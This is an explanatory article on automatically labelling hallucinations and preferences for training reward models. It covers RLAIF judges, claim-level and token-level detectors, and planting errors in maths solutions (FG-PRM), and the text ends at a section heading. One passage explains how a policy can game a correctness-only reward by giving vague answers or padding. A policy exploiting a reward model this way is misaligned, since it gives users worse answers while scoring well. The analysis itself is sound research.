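# Automatic generation of hallucination and preference labels for training reward models

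## The labels a reward model learns from

A reward model scores the outputs of another model and is mainly used to train language models. The model being trained, called the policy, writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model learns how to score from labelled examples, which people supplied in the early systems. Automatic label generation produces these labels without human annotators. It must mark hallucinated content, meaning content that is false or unsupported, and it must produce preferences between outputs, including ones that rank a vague or trivial answer below a good one even though the vague answer contains nothing false.

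The best-known recipe produced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes its three steps. First, contractors wrote sample answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt, and the team trained a reward model to predict which output a contractor would prefer. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to train the fine-tuned model to earn a higher reward, minus a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The penalty is needed because the reward model is only a proxy for human preference. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* explains that the reward model was trained on a small number of comparisons from a narrow range of texts.

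A reward model can also work without further training of the policy. In best-of-N selection, the policy generates N outputs for one prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest score from the reward model.

### Two forms of supervision

One kind of training example is the preference pair: two outputs for the same prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. To turn pairs into scores, most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of contests. It gives every item a positive strength p and sets the chance that item i beats item j at p(i) / (p(i) + p(j)). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the training loss from there. Write each strength as e^r, where r is the reward model's score, and divide top and bottom by the strength of the chosen output. The chance that the chosen output wins becomes

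σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training makes the observed choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal. It falls to 0.13 when the chosen output scores 2 points higher and rises to 2.13 when that output scores 2 points lower, so the pairs that the model ranks incorrectly affect its training most. A ranking of nine outputs yields 36 pairs, and a ranking of four yields six.

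The loss depends only on the difference between scores. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change the loss, so no particular score means "true" or "acceptable". The label "chosen" is also relative. Lambert notes that both outputs in a pair may be right, or both wrong, and that a reward model can still learn from the comparison.

The other form of supervision is absolute. An annotator or a program marks an output as correct (y = 1) or incorrect (y = 0), the reward model predicts a probability p that it is correct, and training minimizes the cross-entropy loss

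loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)].

Labels can cover different amounts of text. An outcome label covers a whole solution, and the usual implementation copies it to every token (a word or piece of a word that a language model handles as a unit). A process label covers one step of a solution, and a reward model trained on such labels is called a process reward model. The formula also allows a separate label for each token, which could mark the exact words that are hallucinated.

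Outcome labels are easy to automate wherever a program can check the final answer, as in most school mathematics, but they mark a solution as correct even if it reaches the right answer by bad reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) treats such solutions as a form of hallucination that outcome supervision fails to catch. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, paid people to label 800,000 individual steps across 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems. The reward model they trained on these labels picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems in a test subset. On newer exam questions in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, it picked a correct solution from 100 samples 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on outcome labels and 61.3% for a simple majority vote. The two reward models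 were trained on different solutions, which makes the comparison less clear, but step labels also gave better results in a smaller experiment that used identical solutions and varied only the supervision.

Correctness labels convert into preference pairs, with a correct output as chosen and an incorrect one as rejected. The reverse conversion isn't possible, because a preference alone doesn't show whether the rejected answer contained a falsehood or was just badly written.

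*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, by raising the probability of the chosen output relative to the rejected one. Its loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with β log(π(output) / π_ref(output)) in place of the score, where π is the policy's probability for the output, π_ref is a frozen reference model's probability for it, and β sets how strongly the method keeps the policy close to the reference model.

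### Four answers about a bridge

An invented example helps show what the labels have to capture. Suppose a user asks for a description of a bridge and supplies a source text that reads "opened in 1932, carries road and rail". The user receives four answers.

- Answer A: the bridge opened in 1932 and carries road and rail.
- Answer B: the bridge opened in 1932 and carries road, rail and a tram line. There was never a tram line.
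- Answer C: the bridge opened in the 1930s and carries traffic.
- Answer D: the bridge opened in 1932, carries road and rail, and has a steel main span. The span really is steel, but the source text does not mention it.

B contains a hallucination. C is a poor answer but contains no hallucination, since everything in it follows from the source. Whether D contains one depends on which of two common definitions is used. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri et al., 2026) distinguishes them. Under reference faithfulness, an answer fails if any claim in it lacks support in the supplied text, so D fails. Under factual correctness, an answer fails only if a claim contradicts the text or if a specific claim, such as a date or a name, is false, so D passes.

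| Answer | Reference faithfulness | Factual correctness | Preferences it should get |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | pass | above B and C |
| B | fail | fail | below A and D; below C if truth outranks detail |
| C | pass | pass | below A |
| D | fail | pass | below A for a strict summary; level with A or above it for an open question |

The right definition depends on the task. For a summary, or for an answer that should rest on retrieved documents, faithfulness is often what matters, as Valjakka and colleagues accept. For a general question with a short reference answer, faithfulness penalizes the model for adding correct information that the reference lacks. Ouyang and colleagues counted hallucinations on tasks where the output should contain only information from the input, and found a rate of 21% for InstructGPT against 41% for GPT-3. These rates measure faithfulness, so an answer like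 D would have counted as a hallucination for either model.

A labeler also can't tell B from D using the source text alone. Both add something it never mentions, and only outside knowledge reveals that the steel is real and the tram line is not. How much this matters depends on how often such additions are true. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) reported that over 90% of the additions that summarization systems made to their sources were erroneous, so treating every D as a B would have mislabeled few additions in that data. But the same study found that models with pretrained parameters had the highest share of true additions, and the larger that share, the more additions this approach mislabels.

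A and C both pass under either definition, so a single yes/no label gives them the same mark. The cross-entropy loss is then lowest when the reward model assigns both a probability close to 1, and nothing in the training data trains it to score A higher. Turning the labels into pairs does not help, because the pairs rank A over B and C over B but do not rank A against C. Finer labels also fail to separate A from C, since each claim in C is correct on its own.

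A policy that trains against such a reward model has something to gain from being vague. If each claim that it makes has a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others, an answer with two claims passes 90% of the time and an answer with ten passes 60% of the time. Saying less is the safer course. A preference pair that puts A above C would correct this, and so would a second label for quality. (Placing C above B takes a further rule, that freedom from falsehood counts before detail. A rater going by overall impression might well pick B, which has the year and both kinds of traffic right.)

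Answers like C turn up in real evaluations. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), a benchmark of how well models keep to a supplied document, gives the example of a response that offers little more than that wind energy is renewable and clean but has some challenges. Every claim is grounded, but the response doesn't do what the user asked. The benchmark therefore has a language model judge separately whether a response is "eligible", meaning that it addresses the request. Its successor, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), marks ineligible responses as inaccurate. This separates C from A but gives C the same final mark as B, which is tolerable in a leaderboard but discards information that a reward model could use.

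Human labelling schemes have faced the same problem, and most have dealt with it by adding more kinds of labels. For evaluation, the InstructGPT contractors rated each output's quality from 1 to 7 and separately marked whether it contained a hallucination. Lightman and colleagues let annotators label a step "neutral", for instance when it was technically valid but a poor suggestion, which postponed the decision on whether to count it as good or bad. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) went furthest, collecting separate feedback on each type of error, including factual mistakes, irrelevance and missing information. Training on one overall preference greatly reduced factual errors but made the policy's outputs more irrelevant, repetitive and incoherent than before. Training on the separate signals did better on every error type. Its advantage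 in overall comparisons was modest, with raters favouring the fine-grained system in 30.5% of cases and the other in 24.5%. So a preference pair can record that A beats C, but if it combines all the reasons into one judgement, the reward model may still learn the wrong reason.

### Why researchers want to automate the labels

Cost is the obvious reason to generate labels automatically. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs at least a dollar, and sometimes more than ten, while one from a language model costs less than a cent. At those rates, labeling 100,000 pairs costs at least $100,000 with people and less than $1,000 with a model. Human labels also take time to collect. A typical contract runs for about six weeks, and teams may discard much of the early data while they refine their instructions.

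Checking facts makes this worse. Anyone can see in seconds that C is vaguer than A, but labelling B and D for factual correctness takes research. The rater has to find out what the span consists of and confirm that no tram ever ran, and failing to find a tram line in one book doesn't prove there wasn't one. OpenAI noted in its early summarization work that some questions would take people a lot of research to verify, and that collecting enough of these judgements to train a model would take a long time. Under time pressure, a rater may go by tone instead. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that labellers may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

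People also disagree with one another. In the InstructGPT project, the contractors who produced the training data agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons (± 1.5 points), and a second group, who produced none of it, agreed on 77.3% (± 1.3 points). Chance agreement would be 50%. If every pair had a truly better answer, and raters erred independently and equally often, 72.6% agreement would mean that each rater was right about 84% of the time. Neither assumption is quite true, so 84% is only a rough guide to the accuracy of a single human label. The reward models predicted human preferences at similar rates, 72.4% for the contractors who produced their training data and 69.6% for contractors outside the training set.

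Some of this disagreement could probably be reduced. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. They agreed on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed, though discussion can also produce agreement by persuasion. Asking a narrower question also helps. In a study by Valjakka and colleagues, two annotators judged only whether answers were factually correct, and they could look things up. They reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 on 300 answers, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This is strong agreement by the usual standards, though kappa is not on the same scale as raw percentages. People probably find it harder to agree on which answer is better than on whether an answer contains anything false, and an automatic procedure has to judge both.

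Whether a machine's labels are noisier than a person's is itself in dispute. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *RMBoost*, hold that preferences predicted by a language model are noisier than human ones. Lambert's rule of thumb is nearly the reverse: human data has high noise and low bias, synthetic data low noise and high bias. Part of the gap may be verbal, because a judge that always favours longer answers is perfectly consistent and often wrong. How often automatic labels are right is a matter for measurement, and the answer depends on where the label comes from. There are five main views on where a trustworthy one can be found:

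- A capable language model can read the outputs, apply written criteria much as a human rater would, and supply its verdict as the label.
- It is safer to plant an error on purpose, as Li, Luo and Du (2024), in *FG-PRM*, do with steps in mathematical solutions, because whoever adds the tram line to answer A knows in advance that the result is false.
- A label should rest on a check against something outside the model's judgement, such as a retrieved document, a program's result or a known final answer.
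- The policy's own uncertainty can supply the label, since a model that gives a different opening year each time it answers is probably making the year up.
- Automatic labels need a human anchor, whether people label the hardest cases themselves or a sample against which to test the rest.

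## Letting a language model judge the outputs

The argument for replacing human annotators with a language model is that annotators apply a page of written instructions to a prompt and some outputs, and a capable model can read the same instructions. Its verdicts don't have to be perfect, since people disagree on roughly a quarter of comparisons, and a reward model only has to learn what thousands of verdicts have in common. A model can also report how confident it is, which a single human vote doesn't show, and its judgement should improve with each new generation of models. Checking is also easier than writing, so a model that invents a detail in a long description may still answer correctly when asked about that detail alone.

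The approach goes back to Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. A model revised its own answers, and a reward model then learned from a mixture of human and AI preferences. The resulting assistant outperformed one trained by supervised fine-tuning, but the experiment did not directly compare human with AI feedback, as Lee, Phatale and colleagues note in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024). Their study of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), first released in 2023, made that comparison. The models in both studies are now several generations old, but later pipelines build on the procedure.

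### How a model labels a preference pair

Lee and colleagues give the judge a prompt with instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, the source text with two candidate outputs, and an ending such as "Preferred Summary=". The short instructions are just a request to pick the better summary, while the detailed ones define coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, much like a guide for human raters. The team can also have the judge write an explanation first, then add it to the prompt before asking for the verdict.

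The next token should be "1" or "2". The team reads the log-probability of each and applies a softmax, which exponentiates both numbers and divides each result by the sum of the two results. In the bridge example, answer A is listed first and answer C second. If the model gives "1" a probability of 0.60 and "2" a probability of 0.15, with the rest spread over other tokens, the softmax gives A 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15) = 0.80 and C 0.20.

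The order of the candidates affects the verdict. In one experiment, the largest judge picked the same position in both orders for 18% of pairs, usually the first position. The smallest did so for 56% of pairs, nearly always picking the second. The remedy is to run every pair in both orders and average the scores. If A gets 0.80 when it comes first and 0.60 when it comes second, its final label is 0.70. A judge that gave 0.9 to whatever came first would give A 0.9 and then 0.1, which averages to 0.5, a label that favors neither candidate.

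The reward model then trains on this soft label. Write q for the label of A and d for the score difference r(A) − r(C). The loss is

loss = −[q log σ(d) + (1 − q) log σ(−d)].

The derivative of the loss with respect to the score gap d is σ(d) − q, so the loss is lowest where σ(d) = q, or d = log(q / (1 − q)). For q = 0.70, the best gap is 0.85 points. With a hard label, q = 1, the formula becomes the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, which keeps falling as the gap widens. Soft labels therefore train the reward model to separate the two scores less when the judge is less confident.

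### How RLAIF compared with human feedback

Lee and colleagues compared human and AI feedback by training reward models on the same pairs with either the original human labels or labels from PaLM 2 Large, a Google model. They used 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts and two sets of more than 40,000 dialogue pairs, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. The policies and reward models were much smaller than PaLM 2 Large.

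With the best prompt for each task, the judge agreed with the human label on 78.0% of summary pairs, 69.1% of helpfulness pairs and 72.1% of harmlessness pairs. Human raters of the summary data agreed with one another 73–77% of the time, but comparing the judge's 78.0% with that range favours the judge, because the test included only summary pairs where the human rater had been highly confident. Agreement on summaries rose with the size of the judge, from 62.7% for the smallest model to 73.8% and then 78.0%, which supports the expectation that stronger models will make better labellers.

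The more important test was whether people liked the trained policies' summaries. The baseline in the table is the policy before reinforcement learning. The figures in brackets are estimates for summaries of equal length, since both trained policies wrote longer summaries than the baseline.

| Comparison by human raters | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI-labelled policy preferred to baseline | 71% (59%) | 63% (61%) |
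| Human-labelled policy preferred to baseline | 73% (61%) | 64% (61%) |
| AI-labelled policy preferred to human-labelled policy | 50% (47%) | 52% (50%) |

Length explains a good part of the gain on summaries, and about as much of it for the policy trained on AI labels as for the one trained on human labels. On the harmlessness task, raters judged 88% of the AI-label policy's responses harmless, against 76% for the human-label policy and 64% for the baseline.

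Even a weak judge produced useful labels. When the smallest model labelled the pairs, raters still preferred the resulting policy to the baseline 68% of the time, although that model agreed with people on only 62.7% of pairs. The team also tried dropping the reward model. The small judge rated each output from 1 to 10 during training, and the reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. Raters preferred this policy to the baseline 74% of the time. The main argument for keeping a reward model is then that it saves compute, because the judge labels each pair once instead of running throughout training.

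These results show that people liked the two policies about equally, but they don't measure truthfulness. Lee and colleagues noticed summaries in which the policy trained on human labels hallucinated and the one trained on AI labels did not, such as a summary that gave the writer's age as 20 without any basis in the post. But a blind comparison of 70 examples found no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence. In fields such as medicine and law, the team would keep trained human experts as the gold standard.

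### Judging one claim at a time

Researchers ask the judge narrower questions when they want hallucination labels instead of preferences. Much of this work concerns models that describe images, where the image takes the place of the source text.

Jing and Du (2024), in *FGAIF*, label descriptions of photographs in four steps:

1. They split each description into sub-sentences.
2. ChatGPT breaks each sub-sentence into single facts about objects ("There is a couch"), attributes ("The couch is red") and relations ("A cat is lying on a couch").
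3. LLaVA 1.5, a model that accepts images, receives the photograph and one fact, and judges whether they agree.
4. For each of the three types, the sub-sentence gets a 1 if any fact fails, a 0 if all pass, and a 2 if it contains no fact of that type.

Three reward models, one for each type, learn to predict these labels at the last token of every sub-sentence. During reinforcement learning, the policy receives their weighted penalties at the same points, so the feedback arrives close to the error. To test whether this detail mattered, Jing and Du also trained with a single reward model that scored whole responses, again using AI labels. On MMHal-Bench, which has only 96 questions, the hallucination rate was 60% with the single reward model and 36% with the three specialised ones.

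LLaVA 1.5 hallucinates too, but Jing and Du argue that judging one short fact is much easier than writing a description. Their own results suggest that this depends on the model. The older LLaVA model they trained as the policy answered "yes" to 99% of questions about whether an object was in a picture, and was right about half the time. By contrast, *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports an F1 score of 84.5 for LLaVA 1.5 on the hardest part of the same test. (F1 combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of true cases found.) The older model scored 66.3, about what a model would get by always answering "yes".

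Xiao and colleagues asked GPT-4 and its image-reading version, GPT-4V, to check outputs sentence by sentence and record each hallucination's type, the reason for calling it a hallucination, a severity score and the reason for that score. A wrong minor detail gets 1 point, a noticeable error gets 2, and one that fundamentally changes the viewer's understanding of the scene gets 3. For image descriptions, the judge also received existing annotations of the objects in each picture, their attributes and their positions, so the resulting hallucination labels depend partly on earlier human work.

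The team then trained a smaller, open model on this feedback to detect hallucinations without GPT-4. When the detector flags errors in an output, another open model rewrites the output to remove them. The rewritten version becomes the chosen output in a preference pair, and the original becomes the rejected one. The team estimates that 16,000 pairs cost $600 this way, compared with $1,600 using GPT-4V and $4,800 using human annotators.

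The detector matters more than the rewriting. When Xiao and colleagues skipped detection and just asked for a better version, 42.1% of the trained policy's responses on an object hallucination benchmark contained an error, compared with 5.3% when they used the detector. With coarser feedback from GPT-4V, the rate was 17.0%.

The severity scores enter the DPO loss as a weight S, the average severity over all sentences of the rejected output:

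loss = −log σ(β [log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − S log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))]).

This is ordinary DPO when S = 1. A larger S puts more weight on lowering the probability of the rejected output. Averaging over sentences keeps long outputs from accumulating large penalties, but it also dilutes isolated errors. For example, one fabrication worth 3 points in a ten-sentence answer gives S = 0.3, which is less weight than in ordinary DPO. Removing the weighting raised the error rate modestly, from 5.3% to 6.7%.

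### Judges that train on their own labels

For text, *ANAH-v2* (Gu, Ji and colleagues) divides the judgement into three phases. The labeller decides whether a sentence contains a checkable fact, extracts the relevant passages from reference documents, and then compares the sentence with those passages. A sentence can contain no fact, agree with the document, contradict it, or make a claim that the document can't verify. The last two count as hallucinations.

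The team improves the labeller by alternating between labelling and training, starting with about 12,000 sentences that people have checked. For each new sentence, the labeller produces several answers and chooses the most common hallucination type. From the answers that gave that type, it takes the supporting passage most similar to the others. The team then trains a new labeller on the old and new data and repeats the process. The second round adds responses from 13 more models to the same questions, and the third adds new topics.

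| Round | Labelled sentences | Accuracy on human-checked test data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,188 | 84.85% |
| 2 | 209,241 | 88.18% |
| 3 | 822,520 | 89.55% |

By the second round, a model with 7 billion parameters scored higher than GPT-4, which scored 86.97% on the same test. Using the first labeller for all the new data, without retraining it in between, gave only 86.36%.

A model can learn from its own labels partly because the vote removes mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next. Mistakes that the model makes every time still pass into the next round. The starting data may also contain some of GPT-4's mistakes, since GPT-4 drafted those labels and, according to Gu and colleagues, the people who checked them tended to leave the drafts unchanged.

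Voting raised the accuracy of the first labeller here from 81.67% to 84.85%, but it doesn't help every judge. When Lee and colleagues averaged preferences over 16 sampled explanations, agreement with people fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%. They suspect that randomly sampled explanations are worse than the model's most probable one.

Gu and colleagues also used their labeller for best-of-N selection, keeping whichever of 36 candidate responses had the lowest share of hallucinated sentences. A measure of how well responses agree with the reference material rose from 25.0% to 37.0% for InternLM2-7B and from 31.3% to 36.0% for LLaMA2-7B.

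### Labels for single tokens

The smallest unit a judge can label is the token. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) label tokens in solutions to mathematics problems, where the boundaries between steps can be unclear. Four judge models read each solution and quote the passages they consider wrong. Judges often paraphrase when they quote, so another model call matches each quotation to the exact words of the solution. Every token inside a quoted passage gets a 1, and all other tokens get a 0.

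Each judge reads the solution several times, and its label for each token is the average over those readings. The final label is a weighted average over the four judges. Min and colleagues fit the weights on a small set of solutions labelled by stronger and more expensive models, so a judge whose labels often differ from theirs gets a lower weight. For example, suppose the judges have weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If the first two flag a token in every reading, the third in half of its readings and the fourth in none, the token's label is 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.8.

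Hallucinated tokens are rare, so a detector could keep its average loss low by giving every token a low score. The training loss corrects for this by giving more weight to the hallucination side. If 95% of tokens have low labels, the hallucination side of the loss gets a weight of 0.95 and the other side gets 0.05.

The smallest detector trained this way has 0.6 billion parameters. On flawed solutions to a standard set of mathematics problems, training raised its token-level F1 score from 9.9 to 63.6. It outscored three of the four judges that supplied its labels, which scored between 44.0 and 55.1 individually, while the fourth scored 71.4. The reference labels in this test came from GPT-5 and o3, two OpenAI models, so the scores measure agreement with stronger judges. Human raters did, however, rate the quality of the mathematics annotations, giving them an average of 4.63 out of 5.

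### Hallucination as one criterion among several

*RAG-Reward* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) makes hallucination one of several criteria for a preference label, whereas the pipelines above look only for errors. It covers retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from documents or data supplied with the question. For each prompt, the team drew two responses from a pool of 12 models. For one version of the dataset, GPT-4o compared the two responses separately on hallucination, comprehensiveness and verbosity, and for web questions also on attribution, meaning whether the response refers to its sources. The response that won on more criteria became the chosen one, and the team discarded ties, which left 35,000 training pairs.

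A reward model trained on the pairs agreed with GPT-4o's label on 83.8% of new pairs, compared with 78.1% for the best of 11 existing reward models. The 83.8% figure measures how well the reward model learned GPT-4o's standard. People who labelled 300 of the pairs by the same procedure agreed with GPT-4o on 71%. GPT-4o confirmed 93.4% of its own verdicts on a second look, but the second prompt included the original verdict, which makes agreement easier.

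Under this voting rule, hallucination has no more weight than verbosity, so a response with an invented detail can win if it is more complete and more concise than its rival. This seems to have been uncommon in practice. Zhang and colleagues report that the chosen responses had a very high win rate on the hallucination criterion and lower win rates on comprehensiveness and verbosity.

### What a judge makes of answers B and C

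A judge that checks answer B claim by claim finds support in the source text for everything except the tram line. Under Jing and Du's rule, that one failure gives the sub-sentence a hallucination label. In Gu and colleagues' scheme, the label would be "unverifiable" because the source text doesn't mention trams. The steel span in answer D would get the same label, even though it is real.

Answer C, in which the bridge opened in the 1930s and carries traffic, passes all of these checks, as answer A does. Best-of-N selection by share of hallucinated sentences therefore does not favour A over C. It even favours padding, because a sentence without a checkable fact counts as clean and lowers the share. The results of Xiao and colleagues may show this effect. On a benchmark of image descriptions, training cut the hallucination rate of LLaVA 1.5 from 36.4% to 13.4%, but its coverage score also fell,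 from 51.0 to 47.3.

A judge that compares whole answers can do better. The detailed instructions of Lee and colleagues list coverage among the criteria, so A should beat C. Choosing between B and C is harder because the instructions don't rank accuracy above coverage. A soft label near 0.5 could mean that the judge can't determine whether the tram line existed, or that it rates an invention and a vague answer as equally bad, and the reward model gets the same number in both cases.

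Voting by criterion shows the trade-off but doesn't resolve it. Between B and C, C wins on hallucination and B wins on comprehensiveness, so the result depends on verbosity. Between A and C, neither answer hallucinates. If the judge rates them equal on that criterion, prefers A for comprehensiveness and prefers C for brevity, the vote is tied, and the procedure discards the pair that would have taught the reward model to prefer A.

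### Prompted judges against trained reward models

Some evidence counts against using a language model as the judge. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) found that language models prompted as judges, without any training for the task, predicted preference labels less accurately than reward models trained on similar preference data. In the RLAIF experiments, reward models trained on human labels were also more accurate than those trained on the judge's labels. On new pairs labelled by people, they scored 79.3% against 74.2% for summaries, 76.0% against 67.8% for helpfulness, and 72.1% against 69.7% for harmlessness.

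Defenders of AI labels reply that this test favours human labels, because the test labels come from the same source as the human training labels. They also argue that what matters is the policy, and people liked the two policies equally. Lee and colleagues also found that a more accurate reward model doesn't always produce a better policy. A reward model trained on labels from the short prompt matched human preferences 77.9% of the time, against 74.2% for one trained on labels from the detailed prompt with explanations. Yet raters preferred the summaries of the policy trained with the detailed prompt's labels 59% of the time. This comparison covers only two policies, so it shows that a more accurate reward model can produce a worse policy, but not how often this happens.

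*Generative Reward Models* itself offers the other reply, which is to train the judge. The model writes out its reasoning before each verdict, and further training reinforces the reasoning that led to the correct label. Judges trained this way roughly matched ordinary reward models on familiar data and outperformed them on unfamiliar tasks. The training still requires trusted labels, so this approach is only partly consistent with the original claim that a capable model can judge outputs from written instructions alone.

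## Planting errors so that the label is known in advance

Training a judge takes trusted labels, and one way to get them is to insert errors on purpose instead of looking for them in finished outputs. For example, if we add the tram line to answer A about the bridge to make answer B, we already know B's label, including which words are false and what kind of error they contain. A judge has to infer all of this and can get any part wrong.

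Planting errors also takes little compute. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, built 22,000 pairs of image captions in ten seconds on one processor core, because their edits only replace or rearrange words. Developers can also control how often each kind of error appears, so mistakes that a model rarely makes can still be common in the training data.

The approach assumes that the edit makes the output worse, which often needs checking, and that a reward model trained on planted errors will also recognise natural ones, meaning flaws that a model produces unprompted. The main objection is to the second assumption, because the reward model may learn to detect signs of the planting instead of the error itself.

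### How FG-PRM plants a mistake

Li and colleagues plant errors in single steps of solutions to mathematics problems and use them to train the process reward models that make up FG-PRM. They distinguish six types of hallucination.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Context inconsistency | The step contradicts the question | The question has someone giving away 2 apples, and the step says 3 |
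| Logical inconsistency | The step contradicts an earlier step | After "a week has 7 days", the step multiplies 24 hours by 6 |
| Instruction inconsistency | The step ignores an instruction | The user wants a fraction and gets 0.25 |
| Calculation error | The arithmetic is wrong | 2 × (4 + 3) = 16 |
| Factual inconsistency | The step contradicts a known fact | One mile is 1.5 kilometres |
| Fabrication | The step relies on something that nobody can verify | "Euler's Third Theorem" |

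The process starts with correct solutions to 700 training problems from each of two benchmarks, GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, and MATH, which is harder. Not every step can contain every type of error. A line of pure arithmetic, for example, contains no real-world fact to get wrong. A language model therefore uses the question and the steps so far to check which types of error the latest step could contain. For a calculation error, the step must contain a calculation or formula. For a context inconsistency, it must repeat information from the question. For a logical inconsistency, it must repeat something from an earlier step that was not in the question. For a factual inconsistency, it must introduce a real-world fact for the first time. For each type, the model outputs an explanation followed by "Yes" or "No".

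After finding a suitable place for an error, the pipeline gives Llama-3-70B the question and the correct steps up to that point, and prompts it to continue the reasoning with an incorrect step. Each prompt covers one type of error and includes two worked examples that explain how the mistake was introduced. The error must also be subtle. A fabrication must be plausible, fit the surrounding text and not contradict well-known facts, so that a reader will not notice it immediately. Li and colleagues used this method to expand the solutions from each benchmark to 12,000 examples, with the six types in equal proportion.

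The label is correct only if Llama-3-70B writes the wrong step it was asked for, and it may write a correct one instead. In a trial with 50 examples of each type, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded about as often as Llama-3-70B. Li and colleagues chose the open model because the other two would have cost more than $400 for 12,000 examples.

### Six detectors and one score

FG-PRM consists of six process reward models, one for each type of mistake. Each model takes as input the question and the whole solution, with a marker after every step, and predicts at each marker whether the preceding step contains its type of mistake. Training uses the cross-entropy loss, summed over the steps.

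To rank complete solutions, FG-PRM combines the predictions into one number. Let p(t, i) be the probability that step i is free of type t. Then

score = Σₜ Σᵢ log p(t, i),

where t runs over the six types and i over the steps. (The paper also describes the six outputs as probabilities that a mistake is present, but the formula would then favour bad solutions.) A step that all six detectors consider clean adds almost nothing to the sum, and Li and colleagues conclude that the length of a solution does not affect its score. That holds only when the probabilities are very close to 1. If every detector gives every step 0.95, each step lowers the score by 0.31, and ten additional correct steps lower it by 3.1. A single mistake that one detector catches with a probability of 0.07 lowers it by only 2.7.

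The 0.07 comes from an example in the paper, a problem about the surface area of a box. One step misuses an earlier formula, and the detector for logical inconsistency scores it 0.07, while a model trained without the six types scores it 0.80. However, the step before it gives 2 × 5 × 7 as 74 instead of 70, and FG-PRM misses this error, scoring the step 0.87.

### What FG-PRM detects

Li and colleagues first tested the detectors on planted errors that they had held back. In the table, precision is the share of a detector's flags that are correct, and recall is the share of errors it finds. Both are averaged over the error types. The last two columns leave out fabrication, the type on which the results differ most.

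| Detector | Precision | Recall | Precision without fabrication | Recall without fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), prompted | 51% | 57% | 44% | 50% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, prompted | 47% | 53% | 38% | 44% |
| Process reward model trained on human step labels | 41% | 49% | 39% | 46% |
| FG-PRM | 48% | 56% | 46% | 55% |

More than half of FG-PRM's alarms are false, so its detectors are modest, but they do better than the model trained on ordinary step labels for every error type. The prompted models are much better at detecting fabrication. Claude 3 Haiku found 99% of the invented facts, while FG-PRM found 64%. Li and colleagues attribute this to size, since a larger model knows more about the world and can more easily notice that a theorem doesn't exist. Both prompted models are now several generations old, and a current one would probably do better on the other types too.

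The second test used natural errors. ChatGPT solved problems from MATH, and five specialists in language processing labelled its mistakes, collecting 50 solutions for each type. The detectors' scores did not collapse, as they should have if the detectors had learned only how Llama-3-70B plants a mistake. For context inconsistency, FG-PRM reached an F1 score of 0.526 on the natural errors, compared with 0.488 on the planted ones. It still beat the prompted models on context and logical inconsistencies and did worse than them on facts and fabrications. However, every solution in this test contained at least one mistake of the relevant type, so false alarms were less likely than in ordinary use.

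### Choosing among 64 solutions

The detectors can also serve as reward models for best-of-N selection. Llama-3-70B wrote 64 solutions to each test problem, and each reward model picked one. The table shows how often the pick was correct when all the reward models started from Longformer, a small language model for long texts.

| Selection method | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, no reward model | 88% | 48% |
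| Process reward model, human step labels | 89% | 53% |
| Process reward model, Math-Shepherd data | 91% | 54% |
| One process reward model, planted errors marked only as wrong | 89% | 54% |
| FG-PRM, planted errors marked by type | 94% | 57% |

Math-Shepherd labels steps automatically by checking them against known answers. The tests used only 100 problems from each benchmark, though most of the gains over choosing the most common answer were statistically significant. Starting from Llama-3-8B, FG-PRM scored 93% on GSM8K and 58% on MATH. Removing any one of its six detectors made that version worse. Removing the calculation-error detector lowered the scores most, by 4 points on GSM8K and 5 on MATH.

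The fourth row shows that planted errors with a plain "wrong" label worked about as well as human step labels, even though there were many more of them. FG-PRM's advantage therefore comes from how it uses the error types. Naming the types isn't enough, because a single model that chose between the six types and "no error" reached only 90% and 54%. Li and colleagues found that this model leaned towards "no error", since any one type is rare in its training data. Six separate models avoid this problem, though part of their advantage may come from adding up six models' outputs.

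### Are planted errors easier to spot?

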